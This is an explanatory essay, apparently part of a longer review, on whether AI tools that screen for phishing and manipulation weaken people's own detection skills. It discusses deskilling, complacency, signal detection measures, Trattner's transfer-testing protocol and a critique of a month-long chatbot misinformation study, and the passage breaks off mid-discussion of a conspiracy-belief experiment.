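# Does AI protection against manipulation weaken people's own ability to detect it?

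## What it would mean for protection to erode a skill

Many people now read their messages through software that screens them for deception. Mail providers filter out fraudulent email, AI tools check the claims in news stories, and researchers have built interfaces that warn users when a chatbot is steering the conversation. A protective assistant is an AI system that filters, flags, explains or argues against attempts to deceive or manipulate its user. Beyond its immediate effects, using such a system for a long time could either improve or weaken the user's own judgement.

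A clerk pays invoices at a small firm, where for a year an AI assistant has removed fake invoices and password requests from the clerk's mail. Then a fake invoice gets through, in a regular supplier's name but with new bank details, and the clerk pays it. Or suppose the clerk instead moves to an employer with no such assistant, receives a similar invoice in the first week, and pays that one. In either case, the year of protection may have weakened the clerk's judgement. But the clerk may never have been able to spot such a fake, or may have been able to and not looked. At the old firm, though not at the new one, the clerk also had some reason to think the message had already been checked.

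The message in the story is an example of phishing, in which a message poses as legitimate to obtain money, passwords or access. (The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists several definitions, some of which cover only the theft of sensitive information.) Phishing is one form of manipulation, which is influence that works by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness in judgement, rather than by giving the person reasons to weigh. Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts by whether they stress trickery, pressure or the bypassing of reason. It also points out that manipulation is not always hidden, since people notice when someone is nagging them or making them feel guilty.

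*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by the process each uses. Rational persuasion has open goals and offers evidence that the target can scrutinise, while manipulation bypasses or weakens the target's capacity to reason. The paper treats deception as a type of manipulation and coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, as a separate category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasises the target's lack of full awareness or understanding. Under any of these definitions, spotting manipulation takes more than spotting falsehood, because a chatbot can steer someone into a bad loan using only true statements.

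### What the assistant leaves the user to do

AI assistants differ in how much of the judging they leave to the user, and this probably affects the user's skill more than the assistants' accuracy does.

A silent filter blocks a message before it reaches the clerk, who neither judges it nor learns that it existed. Filtering also changes which attacks the clerk sees, because only the few that are good enough to pass the filter arrive, and these are unusually hard to detect. A clerk who falls for one has failed a harder test than colleagues with unfiltered mail usually face.

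When the AI warns the clerk, the message arrives with a label, such as a red banner across the top. The clerk still has to decide what to do, but can do so from the banner alone, without examining the message to work out what triggered the banner.

An explained warning shows why a message was flagged. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) describe one for chatbot conversations in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Tags beneath a reply show what kind of pressure it applies. A user who opens a flagged reply sees the manipulative wording highlighted, the name of the tactic (such as flattery or an appeal to authority), and the hidden incentive it may serve. The user can check this explanation against the text and could, in principle, apply it to a later message that has no tag.

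In a dialogue, the clerk and the assistant discuss the message. The clerk can ask why it looks wrong, object, or offer a verdict first and find out what was mistaken in it. This gives the clerk the most opportunity to use their own judgement, but doesn't ensure that they do, because an assistant that opens with its conclusion is only giving a longer warning.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, similarly distinguishes checking tools by whether they display a checking step only as a cue, require the user to carry it out, or make it optional. Trattner also cautions that more clicking doesn't necessarily mean more learning, which depends on whether the user performs, rehearses or picks up operations that will be useful later. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) likewise focuses on how people interact with AI rather than whether it is available. Users therefore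 also have to judge whether the help leaves them enough practice.

### Why an unaided result can be poor

Suppose the clerk does badly at the end of the year on an unaided test, meaning a test of detecting manipulation without the assistant or any equivalent AI help. There are four possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions about what happens next.

Deskilling happens when relying on the tool makes the clerk lose a skill they already had. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) uses the word this way, for workers who lose abilities they had before a technology was introduced. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) adds that skills erode only when people no longer need to exercise them regularly. So the clerk can lose the ability to tell a fake invoice from a real one only if they once had it. Recovering it should take practice, since telling the clerk to be careful does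 not restore the skill, but relearning should be quicker than learning it for the first time. Colleagues who were once as good as the clerk at spotting fakes, and who kept sorting their own mail, should now be better at it.

A clerk in a first job may have no skill at detecting manipulation to lose, but relying on the tool could keep them from learning what practice without it would have taught. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, calls this "never-skilling" and conjectures that it is less visible than deskilling. Assessments that assume earlier competence will not show a decline in a skill that was never learned. The paper adds that there is still no direct evidence of the problem in clinical trainees.

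If this is what happened to the clerk, the clerk would have done just as badly on a test on the first day, and will improve at a beginner's pace once the assistant is gone. People who spent the year practising without an assistant should be better than the clerk, while those who had neither help nor practice should be about the same. The explanation also assumes that the clerk would have learned from the missed practice, which is uncertain because ordinary mail gives poor feedback. A clerk who deletes a genuine message as fraud may never find out, and one who pays a fraudulent invoice may find out weeks later.

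Lowered vigilance is different again, because the skill is intact. Automation complacency means checking a system, or what it monitors, less because the system has been reliable. The clerk could spot the false bank details but does not look. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, traces complacency to other tasks competing for attention. Recovery should be fast once the clerk knows that the filter is off. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* takes it as well established that periodically returning control to the operator can prevent the decline in monitoring. But simple practice does not cure complacency while the automation stays on, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

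A complacent clerk should therefore do as well as people who never had an assistant when they know they are being tested. In ordinary work, with the filter running, the clerk should do worse than those people on the attacks that get past it, so an announced test could miss the problem.

The simplest explanation for a lower score is that the help is gone. Say the clerk and the assistant together catch 95 attacks in 100, and the clerk alone catches 60, the same as a year ago. The clerk's skill has not changed, so there is nothing to recover. The score drops as soon as the assistant is removed, and people of similar ability who never had an assistant score the same as the clerk does alone. Such a drop is easy to mistake for damage. Trattner calls the gap between performance with and without the tool the Tool-Removal Cost, and separates it from the Epistemic Transfer Effect, which is how one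 kind of earlier practice, compared with another, affects later unaided performance.

More than one of these can be true of the same person. An experienced clerk might have forgotten some old tricks and never learned the year's new ones. A single bad score cannot show which apply. Researchers would need at least a score from before the year and a comparison group without the assistant. To detect complacency, they would also need to send an unannounced test message.

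### Sensitivity and response criterion

The phrase "worse at spotting attacks" is also ambiguous. The clerk may have more trouble telling fake messages from honest ones, or may tell them apart as well as ever but want more evidence before raising an alarm. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians worked out in the 1950s, separates these two possibilities. Sensitivity is how well a person tells manipulative items from honest ones, regardless of how readily they raise an alarm. The response criterion is how much suspicion a person needs before calling an item manipulative.

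The theory assumes that every message produces some suspicion in the reader. Fake messages produce more on average, but the bell curves for fake and honest messages overlap, because some honest messages look odd and some fakes look ordinary. The reader sets a threshold and flags whatever exceeds it. A flagged fake is a hit, and a flagged honest message is a false alarm. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both rates together, so to get more hits and fewer false alarms, the reader has to reduce the overlap between the curves.

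Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and a d' of 0 means that the reader cannot tell fake from honest at all. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the threshold. It is positive when the reader is reluctant to raise an alarm and negative when the reader is ready to raise one.

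At the start of the year, say, the clerk catches 80% of fake messages and wrongly flags 20% of honest ones. Then d' = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, and c = 0. A year later the clerk catches 60% and wrongly flags 7.6%. Since z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.076) is −1.43, d' is again about 1.68, while c has risen to 0.59. The clerk now misses 40 attacks in 100, up from 20, with no loss of sensitivity. The table adds two other ways the year could have gone.

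| The clerk's results | Hits | False alarms | d' (about) | c (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Stricter criterion | 60% | 7.6% | 1.68 | 0.59 |
| Lower sensitivity | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Looser criterion | 90% | 34.4% | 1.68 | −0.44 |

A clerk with a stricter criterion and a clerk with lower sensitivity miss the same number of attacks, and only the false alarms tell them apart. (In the lower-sensitivity case c moves too, although the clerk flags as many honest messages as before. The curves have drawn together, and this shifts the midpoint from which c counts.)

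The percentage of correct answers cannot replace d' as a measure of ability. On a test with equal numbers of fake and honest messages, the stricter criterion alone would lower the clerk's score from 80% to about 76%, which looks like a small loss of ability. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives an example of two people who score 84% and 74% but have the same d' of 2.0. A test with only fake messages is even worse, because a person who flags everything gets full marks. Wixted describes testing only one kind of item as a surprisingly common mistake.

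The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Teaching a clerk to recognise fake invoices will do little if the clerk already recognises them but hesitates to speak up. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because their criterion changes, and the remedies for that would fail if they were losing sensitivity.

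The measure d' is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard equal width as an especially doubtful assumption. Complacency can make the criterion stricter, but it can also lower d'. A clerk who stops opening the sender's details has less information about each message, so d' in daily work will fall even though the skill is still there. A fall in d' is therefore evidence of a lost skill only if the clerk was still checking those details.

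### How protection could teach

It is just as reasonable to expect the opposite result. Trattner notes that a helpful system may expose people to better evidence and better strategies, even as it reduces their need to search and compare sources. Ordinary mail gives little feedback, but an assistant that flags messages and explains why gives the clerk labeled examples, with reasons, just when the clerk has a decision to make. Someone who has seen forty warnings about sender addresses one letter away from the real one may well start checking addresses unprompted. If so, after a year the clerk should perform better with the assistant switched off than colleagues who never had it, and better than the clerk did at the start.

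The likely effect on the clerk's skill depends on the kind of protection. A silent filter can't teach the clerk anything because it doesn't show the clerk the messages it blocks. A bare warning identifies the bad messages but leaves the clerk to work out what is bad about them. Explanations supply the reason, and a dialogue can also correct a clerk who reaches the right answer for the wrong reason. The clerk has to read what is on the screen to learn from it, and a busy clerk may notice only the colour of the banner. The same explained warning could therefore train one person while letting another avoid thinking about the message.

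A rise in the number of attacks caught does not prove learning either, because a year of alarms might only make the clerk jumpy. In the last row of the table, misses fall from 20 in 100 to 10, but a third of honest mail comes under suspicion and d' does not change. The claim that protection teaches requires d' to rise on messages the clerk has not seen before. Psychologists use the term transfer for the effect of earlier practice or help on later judgements of new items. A habit of checking for misspelt addresses is useful, but it will not help when somebody breaks into the supplier's real account and sends false bank details from it.

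## How to measure what users keep when the assistant is withdrawn

Researchers usually evaluate a checking tool while people still have it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 crowdworkers an AI system's predictions about whether claims were true, and asked them either to use each prediction or to do more research. The participants could open the documents behind a prediction, and they overwhelmingly named those documents as the most useful information they had. But the AI was present throughout, so the experiment did not test whether the same people would look for documents a month later with no AI to supply them.

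Users' own ratings of how well they manage without the assistant can't replace a test. In the experiment reported in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help raised people's scores while they had it but gave them no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. Yet they rated their success in the unaided round higher than people who had never had the help rated theirs. Higher scores with the AI also went with lower scores without it (a correlation of −0.307 among 97 people). A high assisted score is therefore a poor guide to what someone can do alone, though the correlation doesn't show that the help did harm, because weaker participants may have relied on the AI more.

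### The protocol, step by step

Trattner's *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* proposes a randomised experiment that continues to follow people after the AI tool is withdrawn. Participants judge whether factual claims are true.

Everyone first judges some claims unaided. This baseline measures what people could do beforehand and gives researchers a fair basis for excluding participants. Excluding everyone who did badly during practice would bias the comparison, because weak participants with an AI would pass and weak participants without one would not. The AI group would then look worse later only because it had kept its weaker members. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem in an experiment on fractions by basing exclusions on an easy pretest.

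Researchers then randomly assign each person to one of four groups that differ in how they practise. The answer-first group sees the AI's verdict before weighing the evidence, while the evidence-first group sees the evidence before the verdict. The active-practice group checks claims without the AI, and the fourth group gets no additional practice.

The order may matter. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement. But if evidence-first users learned more, the order might not be the reason, because they also do more work and may feel that the answer is more their own. Trattner therefore treats the result as a comparison of two whole interfaces.

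The active-practice group's task needs equally careful design, because people can complete it without practising the skill. Trattner (2026) suggests using questions that users cannot answer by copying a verdict, in *Verification Learning Theory*, a follow-up that sets out a formal model of learning. For example, the only evidence that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who rarely exercise might be a trial in trained athletes. An assistant can correctly label that evidence insufficient, and a user can repeat the label without reading the evidence. The user is therefore asked which change to the trial would alter the right response: running it for ten weeks instead of eight, say, or running it in adults who rarely exercise. To answer, the user has to notice that the trial didn't study the people the claim is about.

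Straight after practice, participants judge new claims with the tool switched on or off at random. Removing a tool also changes the screen people are used to, so Liu and colleagues gave their control group a sidebar of solutions its members had already seen, and removed it at the same moment as the other group's AI. Trattner worries that judging claims in the immediate test is itself practice, which could shrink, enlarge or reverse the differences that appear later. Choosing at random who takes the immediate test would reveal this effect, but the experiment would need more people.

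Participants then take the delayed test, which uses claims none of them has seen. A test that allows ordinary web searches measures something different from one that allows no outside resources, so Trattner asks researchers to state the access rules, the delay, the comparison group and how much the new claims resemble the old ones.

### What the two quantities measure

The protocol yields the Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) and the Tool-Removal Cost (TRC):

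ETE = average delayed score after practice A − average delayed score after practice B

TRC = average immediate score with the tool on − average immediate score with the tool off

Everyone takes the delayed test without the assistant. ETE is undefined unless the study specifies what practice B was. TRC measures how much the tool currently contributes by comparing people who practised in the same way.

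A large TRC does not prove that users have become dependent. If a vendor replaces an assistant that is right 85% of the time with one that is right 98% of the time, the TRC will probably rise immediately, even though users' skill has not changed. A very small TRC does not prove that users are independent either, since the tool may be bad or people may be ignoring it.

Trattner gives a hypothetical example in which delayed accuracy is 70% after AI practice, 70% after active practice and 60% after no additional practice, and the TRC is 20 points. The ETE is 70 − 70 = 0 points against active practice and 70 − 60 = 10 points against no additional practice. These users do much better with the tool than without it, but they have learned as much as people who practised on their own. Someone who looked only at the TRC might have called them dependent on the tool.

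The first row below is Trattner's example. The other rows keep everything the same except the AI group's delayed score.

| Delayed accuracy after AI practice | ETE against active practice | ETE against no additional practice | TRC | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | +10 | 20 | The AI taught as much as active practice |
| 60% | −10 | 0 | 20 | People missed learning that practice would have given them |
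| 50% | −20 | −10 | 20 | Using the AI left people worse than leaving them alone |

A researcher who used only an active-practice group for comparison would see a deficit in both of the lower rows and could not tell whether people had lost skill or just failed to learn. Comparing them with the group that had no additional practice separates the two. Even the result in the bottom row does not prove deskilling, because people who have just had help may try less hard without it, and the researcher cannot tell low effort from low skill by the score alone.

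The comparison group also helps rule out causes other than AI. In a month-long study of AI conversations about fake news, participants' unaided accuracy fell, but Trattner notes that the study had no comparison group. Accuracy might have fallen because the later claims were harder or the participants were bored.

### Verification on loan

Trattner derives four profiles by crossing the TRC with the ETE against active practice. In "capability building", users retain what they gained and barely need the tool. In "capability plus tool advantage", which Trattner regards as a realistic aim for professional software, they retain what they gained and the tool still adds a good deal. A tool that adds little and teaches nothing is "epistemically inert or de-skilling". The profile most relevant to protective assistants is "verification on loan", in which people do better while the system is present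 but don't keep the benefit, relative to active practice.

In the hypothetical example, people who had practiced with the AI did no better after the assistant was withdrawn than people who had done active practice, so by that comparison the tool's advantage was arguably temporary. But they still did 10 points better than people with no additional practice, so a headline saying that users "gave it all back" would be false.

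If a study finds no statistically significant difference between AI practice and active practice at the delayed test, the two may be equally good, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. To show that they are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide beforehand on the smallest difference that would matter, and they claim equivalence only if the data rule out a difference that large or larger.

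Trattner estimates from simulations, which use no human data, that scores on an 18-claim test would vary between people with a standard deviation of 11 to 12 points. With that much variation, showing that two groups differ by less than 2 points would take about 530 people in each group, and a margin of 1 point would take about 2,100. A margin of 5 points would take only about 85, because the number needed falls with the square of the margin. But the same simulations put the typical benefit of various ways of getting people to check evidence at between 2.4 and 5.8 points, so a study with a margin of 5 would count most of those benefits as no difference.

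### The health-claim study

Trattner illustrates the framework with selected results from a larger collaborative study, which is reported in full separately. The study began with 552 US adults, and 474 of them returned after a median of eight days to judge sixteen new health claims. Accuracy was 88.6% with AI and 69.2% without it in one group, and 92.1% with AI and 64.3% without it in another. These gaps of 19.4 and 27.8 points are not necessarily TRCs, and the larger gap does not by itself show that the second group's interface made people more dependent.

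The gap between assisted and unassisted trials can't be attributed to the tool alone, because the trials came in a fixed order. People get tired, get used to the task, and may carry over something from earlier trials to later ones. Some of these influences would widen the gap and others would narrow it, by unknown amounts. Randomizing when the AI was available would have balanced them out on average.

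The delayed comparison between interfaces is also inconclusive. The odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were about a fifth lower with one interface than with the other (odds ratio 0.791, 95% confidence interval 0.624 to 1.002). If one group got 65% of the claims right, that ratio would put the other at about 59%, with an interval from about 54% to just over 65%. The data are therefore compatible with either a gap of about 11 points or no gap.

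The interval only just includes 1, so this result doesn't establish that one interface left people worse off, or that there was "no difference" between the two. It also can't show that the performance was "on loan", because that requires a comparison with practice without AI, and the odds ratio only compares two interfaces. Trattner draws none of these conclusions, and uses the study to argue for randomising the tool's availability and naming the comparison group.

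The 78 people who didn't return for the later session, 14% of the sample, could also have skewed the results. If one interface had lost more of its struggling users than the other, its delayed scores would be too high.

### How new a new claim should be

Psychologists call transfer near when the new items closely resemble the practised ones, and far when the topic, format or setting differs. For a clerk who has learned to spot a sender's address with one letter changed, spotting another such address is near transfer, and spotting a similarly altered web link is a little further. Detecting a phone caller who is pretending to be from the bank is far transfer, because there is no address to inspect and the clerk must recognise the same kind of impersonation unaided.

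Studies that test only near transfer can therefore overstate how much people learn from protection. The rule in the sports-drink example is that a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied. Trattner would test whether people apply it to a different topic, such as a reading app that is meant for adults learning a second language but was tested only on children. In earlier experiments, people seldom noticed unprompted that a new case called for a rule they knew, though they sometimes carried a statistical rule from one subject to another. Trattner's model leaves out how people recognise which rule an ambiguous case calls for, and with manipulation this may well be the hardest part.

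New items also help to separate learning from caution, much as sensitivity is separated from the response criterion. Trattner has people accept a claim, reject it or withhold judgement, and leaves one rule unpractised. Learning a rule should improve accuracy only on the claims that call for it, whereas greater wariness alone will change results on all claims. When Trattner simulated a moderate rise in wariness with no learning, accuracy fell by 9.8 points on claims that should be accepted and rose by 4.3 points on each of the other two kinds. The average over the three barely changed, so an overall score would have hidden these shifts.

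The test should also include honest items that look slightly wrong. Trattner suggests evidence that only narrowly passes a check, such as a trial in office workers who rarely exercise, cited to support a claim about adults who don't exercise regularly. The equivalent for the clerk is a supplier who really has changed banks.

### Adapting the protocol to manipulation

Trattner designed the protocol for claims, and a claim about a sports drink stays the same after people learn how to check it. But a fraudster who finds that staff now inspect sender addresses will break into a real account and send messages from there. If the delayed test uses messages like those in the practice phase, it will overstate how well people are protected against the attacks they will face next.

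One remedy is to commission new attacks between practice and the delayed test, from writers who know what the assistant flags and how it explains its warnings. Every group should face the same set of attacks. If the writers tailored the attacks to each group, the tests would differ in difficulty, and the scores could not be used to compare the groups' skills. The set also needs both ordinary attacks and attacks that get past the assistant, since people with a filter face a different mix of the two than people without one.

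Stakes are harder to reproduce. Crowdworkers lose nothing by believing a false claim about a sports drink, and paying them for accuracy may not make them careful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice were less willing to withhold an answer, even when the advice was wrong and correct answers earned money. A test of manipulation should therefore let people hold off and check, which is usually the right response for a clerk who receives new bank details. It should also penalize false alarms, since a clerk who blocks every odd invoice will anger suppliers.

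Researchers can't raise the stakes by exposing people to real fraud. Trattner advises against withholding assistance in real, high-stakes decisions where people would normally be entitled to it, and recommends simulations or other low-risk exercises instead. For email, researchers can keep the filter on for genuine attacks and have it let through a few harmless imitations.

This would also address the protocol's biggest gap, which is that it can miss complacency because participants know they are being tested. A better design would have three conditions: the assistant on, the assistant off with the user's knowledge, and the assistant letting test messages through while the user believes it is working normally. The difference between the first two is a TRC. If people catch fewer attacks when they wrongly believe the assistant is working than when they know it is off, the shortfall suggests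 complacency. Participants would have to agree beforehand to receive test messages at unknown times, and agreeing will make some of them more alert for a while.

Unannounced tests need many participants, because researchers can plant only a few messages before staff become suspicious, and one message per person yields little information. If 20% of one group falls for the message and 15% of the other does, a study needs about 900 people in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study also needs some unusual but legitimate messages to measure false alarms.

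Even then, a few practice sessions and a delayed test mostly measure learning. In the follow-up theory, Trattner does not address what happens to skills people already have, or whether judgement erodes in daily use of an assistant whose errors go unnoticed. To test for deskilling, researchers would have to recruit people who are already good at spotting manipulation, give the assistant to a random half, and wait long enough for an unused skill to fade.

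## A month of AI conversations about fake news

Few experiments have followed people who repeatedly get AI help with spotting deception. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed participants for four weeks and, in every session, also tested them on new items without the AI. Participants judged news much better with the AI, but their unaided judgment got worse over the month. According to the abstract, AI help "ultimately degrades" the ability to detect misinformation. The results give some reason to worry, but they support a weaker claim.

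The team recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain through Prolific, an online panel of paid research participants. It analysed the 67 who completed sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4 and passed the attention checks. Participants judged news headlines paired with pictures; half of the pairs were real and half were fabricated with AI. In each session, they first judged four pairs alone, calling each one real or fake and rating their confidence. They then discussed the same four pairs with a chatbot, for up to nine exchanges per pair, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new pairs without the chatbot.

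The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and could search Google. It was instructed to persuade users of the truth about each pair, so it argued with people who had a pair wrong and agreed with people who had it right. This is quite different from tutoring. In one dialogue in the paper, a participant had correctly called an item about the World Economic Forum fake, with 60% confidence. The participant asked who heads the Forum, how much its founder is worth and whether it has a political motive, and the chatbot mostly replied with the Forum's aims and initiatives. The participant's confidence rose to 75%, although the chatbot hadn't pointed out anything in the picture or headline that showed the item was fake. Someone could learn about the Forum from that conversation without learning more about fake news.

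### Accuracy with the AI and without it

Accuracy on the discussed pairs rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points (22.4 at week 0, 15.3 at week 2 and 26.1 at week 4). This is roughly the benefit of an assistant that never makes a mistake, because the team ran 55 randomly chosen pairs through the system before the study and removed the six it misclassified. Nobody can screen real news this way, and a less reliable assistant may do harm even while people are using it. Trattner cites a 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues in which imperfect AI fact-checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

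On the new pairs at the end of each session, accuracy fell by 15.3 points between week 0 and week 4. The figure seems to come from a straight line fitted through all three sessions, which drops by 7.7 points every two weeks. (The paper also reports a direct test of week 4 against week 0, but its F of 12.40 is just the square of the line's t of −3.52, so the two are the same test.)

Nearly all of the decline was on fabricated pairs, where accuracy dropped by 12.9 points every two weeks, or about 26 points over the month. On real pairs, accuracy dropped by 1.5 points every two weeks, well within what chance would produce.

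This pattern suggests a loss of sensitivity. If participants had only become more willing to call stories real, they would have caught fewer fakes but become more accurate on real pairs, and their accuracy on real pairs did not visibly rise. The estimate is imprecise, though. A rise of as much as 9 points over the month would also fit the data, so a greater willingness to call stories real may account for part of the fall. Sensitivity also drops when people stop looking closely, so a lower score does not mean that they have lost the skill.

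### The start of a session and the end of it

Participants worked without the AI twice in every session, and the two scores changed differently. At the start of sessions, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points between week 0 and week 4, which is not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7).

At week 4, participants took the opening test about two weeks after they had last used the chatbot. If using the chatbot had made them lose a skill, that loss should still have been present then. They took the closing test minutes after finishing four dialogues averaging about nine exchanges each. Two temporary conditions could lower scores at that point and disappear by the next session.

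One possible explanation for the decline is fatigue. Participants were presumably tired at the end of the first session too, so fatigue explains the decline only if the sessions became more tiring each time. That is plausible once the novelty had gone, and the closing test also grew from four pairs in the first session to six in the later ones. The other possible explanation is short-term reliance. People who have just watched an AI settle four cases may not look hard at the fifth, and this could get worse as they come to trust it. Rani and colleagues similarly write that participants lost vigilance once they had learned to trust the AI. That would be closer to complacency than to deskilling, and reminding people that they were working without the AI's help might be enough to fix it.

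The transcripts offer only limited support for growing reliance. Phrases of agreement in participants' messages rose from 23.0% at week 0 to 28.5% at week 4. However, the team counted them using a list of keywords that includes "okay", "sure" and "alright", which people type as readily when they are bored as when they are convinced. Questions to the AI rose from 15.6% to 19.9% and then fell to 17.6%, so participants were still asking slightly more at the end of the month than at the beginning.

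Participants may still have lost skill. The interval for the opening test extends to a fall of 15.3 points, the same size as the fall in the closing test. The two falls differ by 8.5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 12 points if the two estimates are independent, so there may be no real difference. By week 2, participants also knew that the chatbot would go through the same pairs with them and that they would get a second try, so they had less reason to make an effort on the opening test. That alone could have lowered their scores.

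Neither score shows any sign of learning. Each participant had completed eight dialogues by the start of week 4, and the data make an improvement of more than about two points unlikely, provided the pairs were equally hard each time. The claim in the paper's full title that the dialogues "build no lasting discernment skills" is easier to defend than the abstract's claim that they degrade those skills.

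The seriousness of the 15.3-point fall also depends on participants' starting accuracy. Suppose they began week 0 with 60% accuracy. The table shows two ways the month could have gone, using invented accuracy levels but the falls the study found.

| Unaided accuracy | Week 0, start | Week 0, end | Week 4, start | Week 4, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first session gave a boost | 60% | 70% | 53% | 55% |
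| The first session gave no boost | 60% | 60% | 53% | 45% |

In the upper row, people did unusually well at the end of the first session, perhaps because the first dialogues taught them something or because that set of pairs was easy. The advantage then faded, but at week 4 they still did no worse after the dialogues than before them. The lower row is much more troubling, because a 40-minute session with the chatbot left people 8 points worse than when they started. The team planned two main tests, the comparison between the start and end of the same session and the gain with the AI, but the written results give numbers only for the gain.

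### What else could have changed in a month

The study had no comparison group without AI, and its details make that gap more serious.

The most serious problem is probably that some pairs were harder than others. After removing the six that the chatbot got wrong, the team had 49 pairs for the whole study. If each week had its own share, it had about sixteen pairs, split between the opening and closing tests, and only half were fakes. Two or three unusually convincing fakes at week 4 could therefore lower many participants' scores at once. Accuracy on fakes would then fall while accuracy on real pairs stayed the same, as happened in the study. The statistical model adjusts for differences in participants' ability but not in the difficulty of the pairs. Giving each participant a random selection from one common pool every week would have solved most of this problem.

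Each person also supplied very little data. With four new pairs in a closing test, one mistake lowers a person's score by 25 percentage points. The statistics reported for the decline imply about 657 judgements, or roughly ten per person over the month. About half were probably of fakes, so the sharp drop in detecting fakes is based on something like 110 judgements per session from the whole group.

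The paper's totals are hard to reconcile with this. It reports 1,512 ratings for each of the three parts of the session, but 67 people judging four pairs in each of three sessions would make only 804. Reaching 1,512 would take 126 people, more than the team recruited. If the total counts each verdict and its confidence rating separately, it represents 756 judgements, which fits 63 people but not 67. The reported 7,203 exchanges with the chatbot do fit 67 people, at about nine for each of 804 dialogues. The 657 judgements are also plausible, because the team left out pairs that participants said they had seen before. The mistake may therefore be only in the description, but this needs checking against the data, which the team says it will release.

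More than a third of the original 105 people are missing from the results, because 28 dropped out and the team excluded another 10 for failing attention checks. The same 67 people took the tests in every session, so a change in who took them can't explain the decline. The losses matter more when judging whether the result applies to other people. Participants earned $8 per session and a $3 bonus for finishing, with no reported payment for correct answers. People who stay to the end for the bonus may be the sort who put in less effort in the third session, while a clerk who could lose the firm's money has more reason to stay alert.

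### Asking questions and giving answers

If a chatbot that argues for the right answer teaches so little, one that asks questions might teach more. To look for signs of this, Rani and colleagues had a language model label the chatbot's moves in their transcripts, then checked which moves went with higher accuracy on fakes, both with the AI and afterwards.

Guiding questions, such as asking which details the user could verify, correlated with slightly worse accuracy while the AI was helping (−0.18) but better accuracy without it (0.29). Repeated follow-up questions showed the same reversal, from −0.12 to 0.19. Asking people to rate their confidence correlated with worse unaided accuracy (−0.42), while questions about lighting, shadows and other visual clues correlated with better accuracy both with and without the AI. The result for guiding questions fits research on learning, which suggests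 that practice that feels harder and goes worse at the time often produces more lasting learning.

This is still weak evidence. Judging by the counts, the analysis covered 48 cases, which matches neither the 67 participants nor the 804 dialogues. Guiding questions appeared in 40 of the 48, so the correlation depends on how the other eight did. The paper also reports correlations for ten kinds of move under two conditions, and about one of those twenty would look significant by chance alone.

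Guiding questions may not have caused the higher unaided accuracy later, because they were more strongly associated with accuracy before any dialogue had taken place (0.46). The chatbot responded to what people wrote, and people who were already good at spotting fakes may have written messages that prompted guiding questions. If so, they would have done well later whatever the chatbot asked.

Random assignment would settle it. The health-claim study that Trattner draws on randomised something related, whether people had to commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's verdict. When the groups were compared after a delay, those who had judged first showed no detectable advantage. The estimate slightly favoured the other group, but the comparison was inconclusive. Guiding questions may still prove useful, because being asked a good question is different from having to answer first. But making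 people do some of the work before they see the answer doesn't guarantee that they will learn.

### Participants who said they had learned

Many participants felt that the chatbot had taught them something. The researchers asked about this at week 0 and week 4 and sorted all 67 people by how their answers changed. The largest group, 18 people, went from doubting the AI to crediting it. One of them complained at week 0 that it cited no sources, but said at week 4 that they had learned to cross-check a story against several credible outlets.

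Rani and colleagues present these 18 as people who felt more able while becoming less so. That may be true, but the decline is an average over all 67 participants, and the paper does not give separate scores for the 18. The sorting is also loose, since they use the same participant, with the same remarks, to illustrate both those who grew sceptical of the AI and those who grew dependent on it.

The test may also have missed what these people had learned. Cross-checking a story requires a search, and the chatbot's instructions stated that the user could not look anything up. In the final test, participants apparently had to judge each item from its headline and picture alone. The chatbot would have struggled under the same conditions. In a small pilot, it classified every item correctly with the picture and search, but only 43% with the picture but no search. If participants had picked up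 the useful habit of looking for a second source before believing a story, their scores would not show it.

It might not show in daily life either, because people can know they should check sources without being in the habit of doing it. Another participant recalled the chatbot's advice to check several sources but said the chatbot had done the checking, which left the participant "fairly passive".

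### Correcting a belief and teaching detection

The chatbot's instructions came from a better-known experiment whose results seem much more hopeful. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, then argued against both for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked with the AI about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

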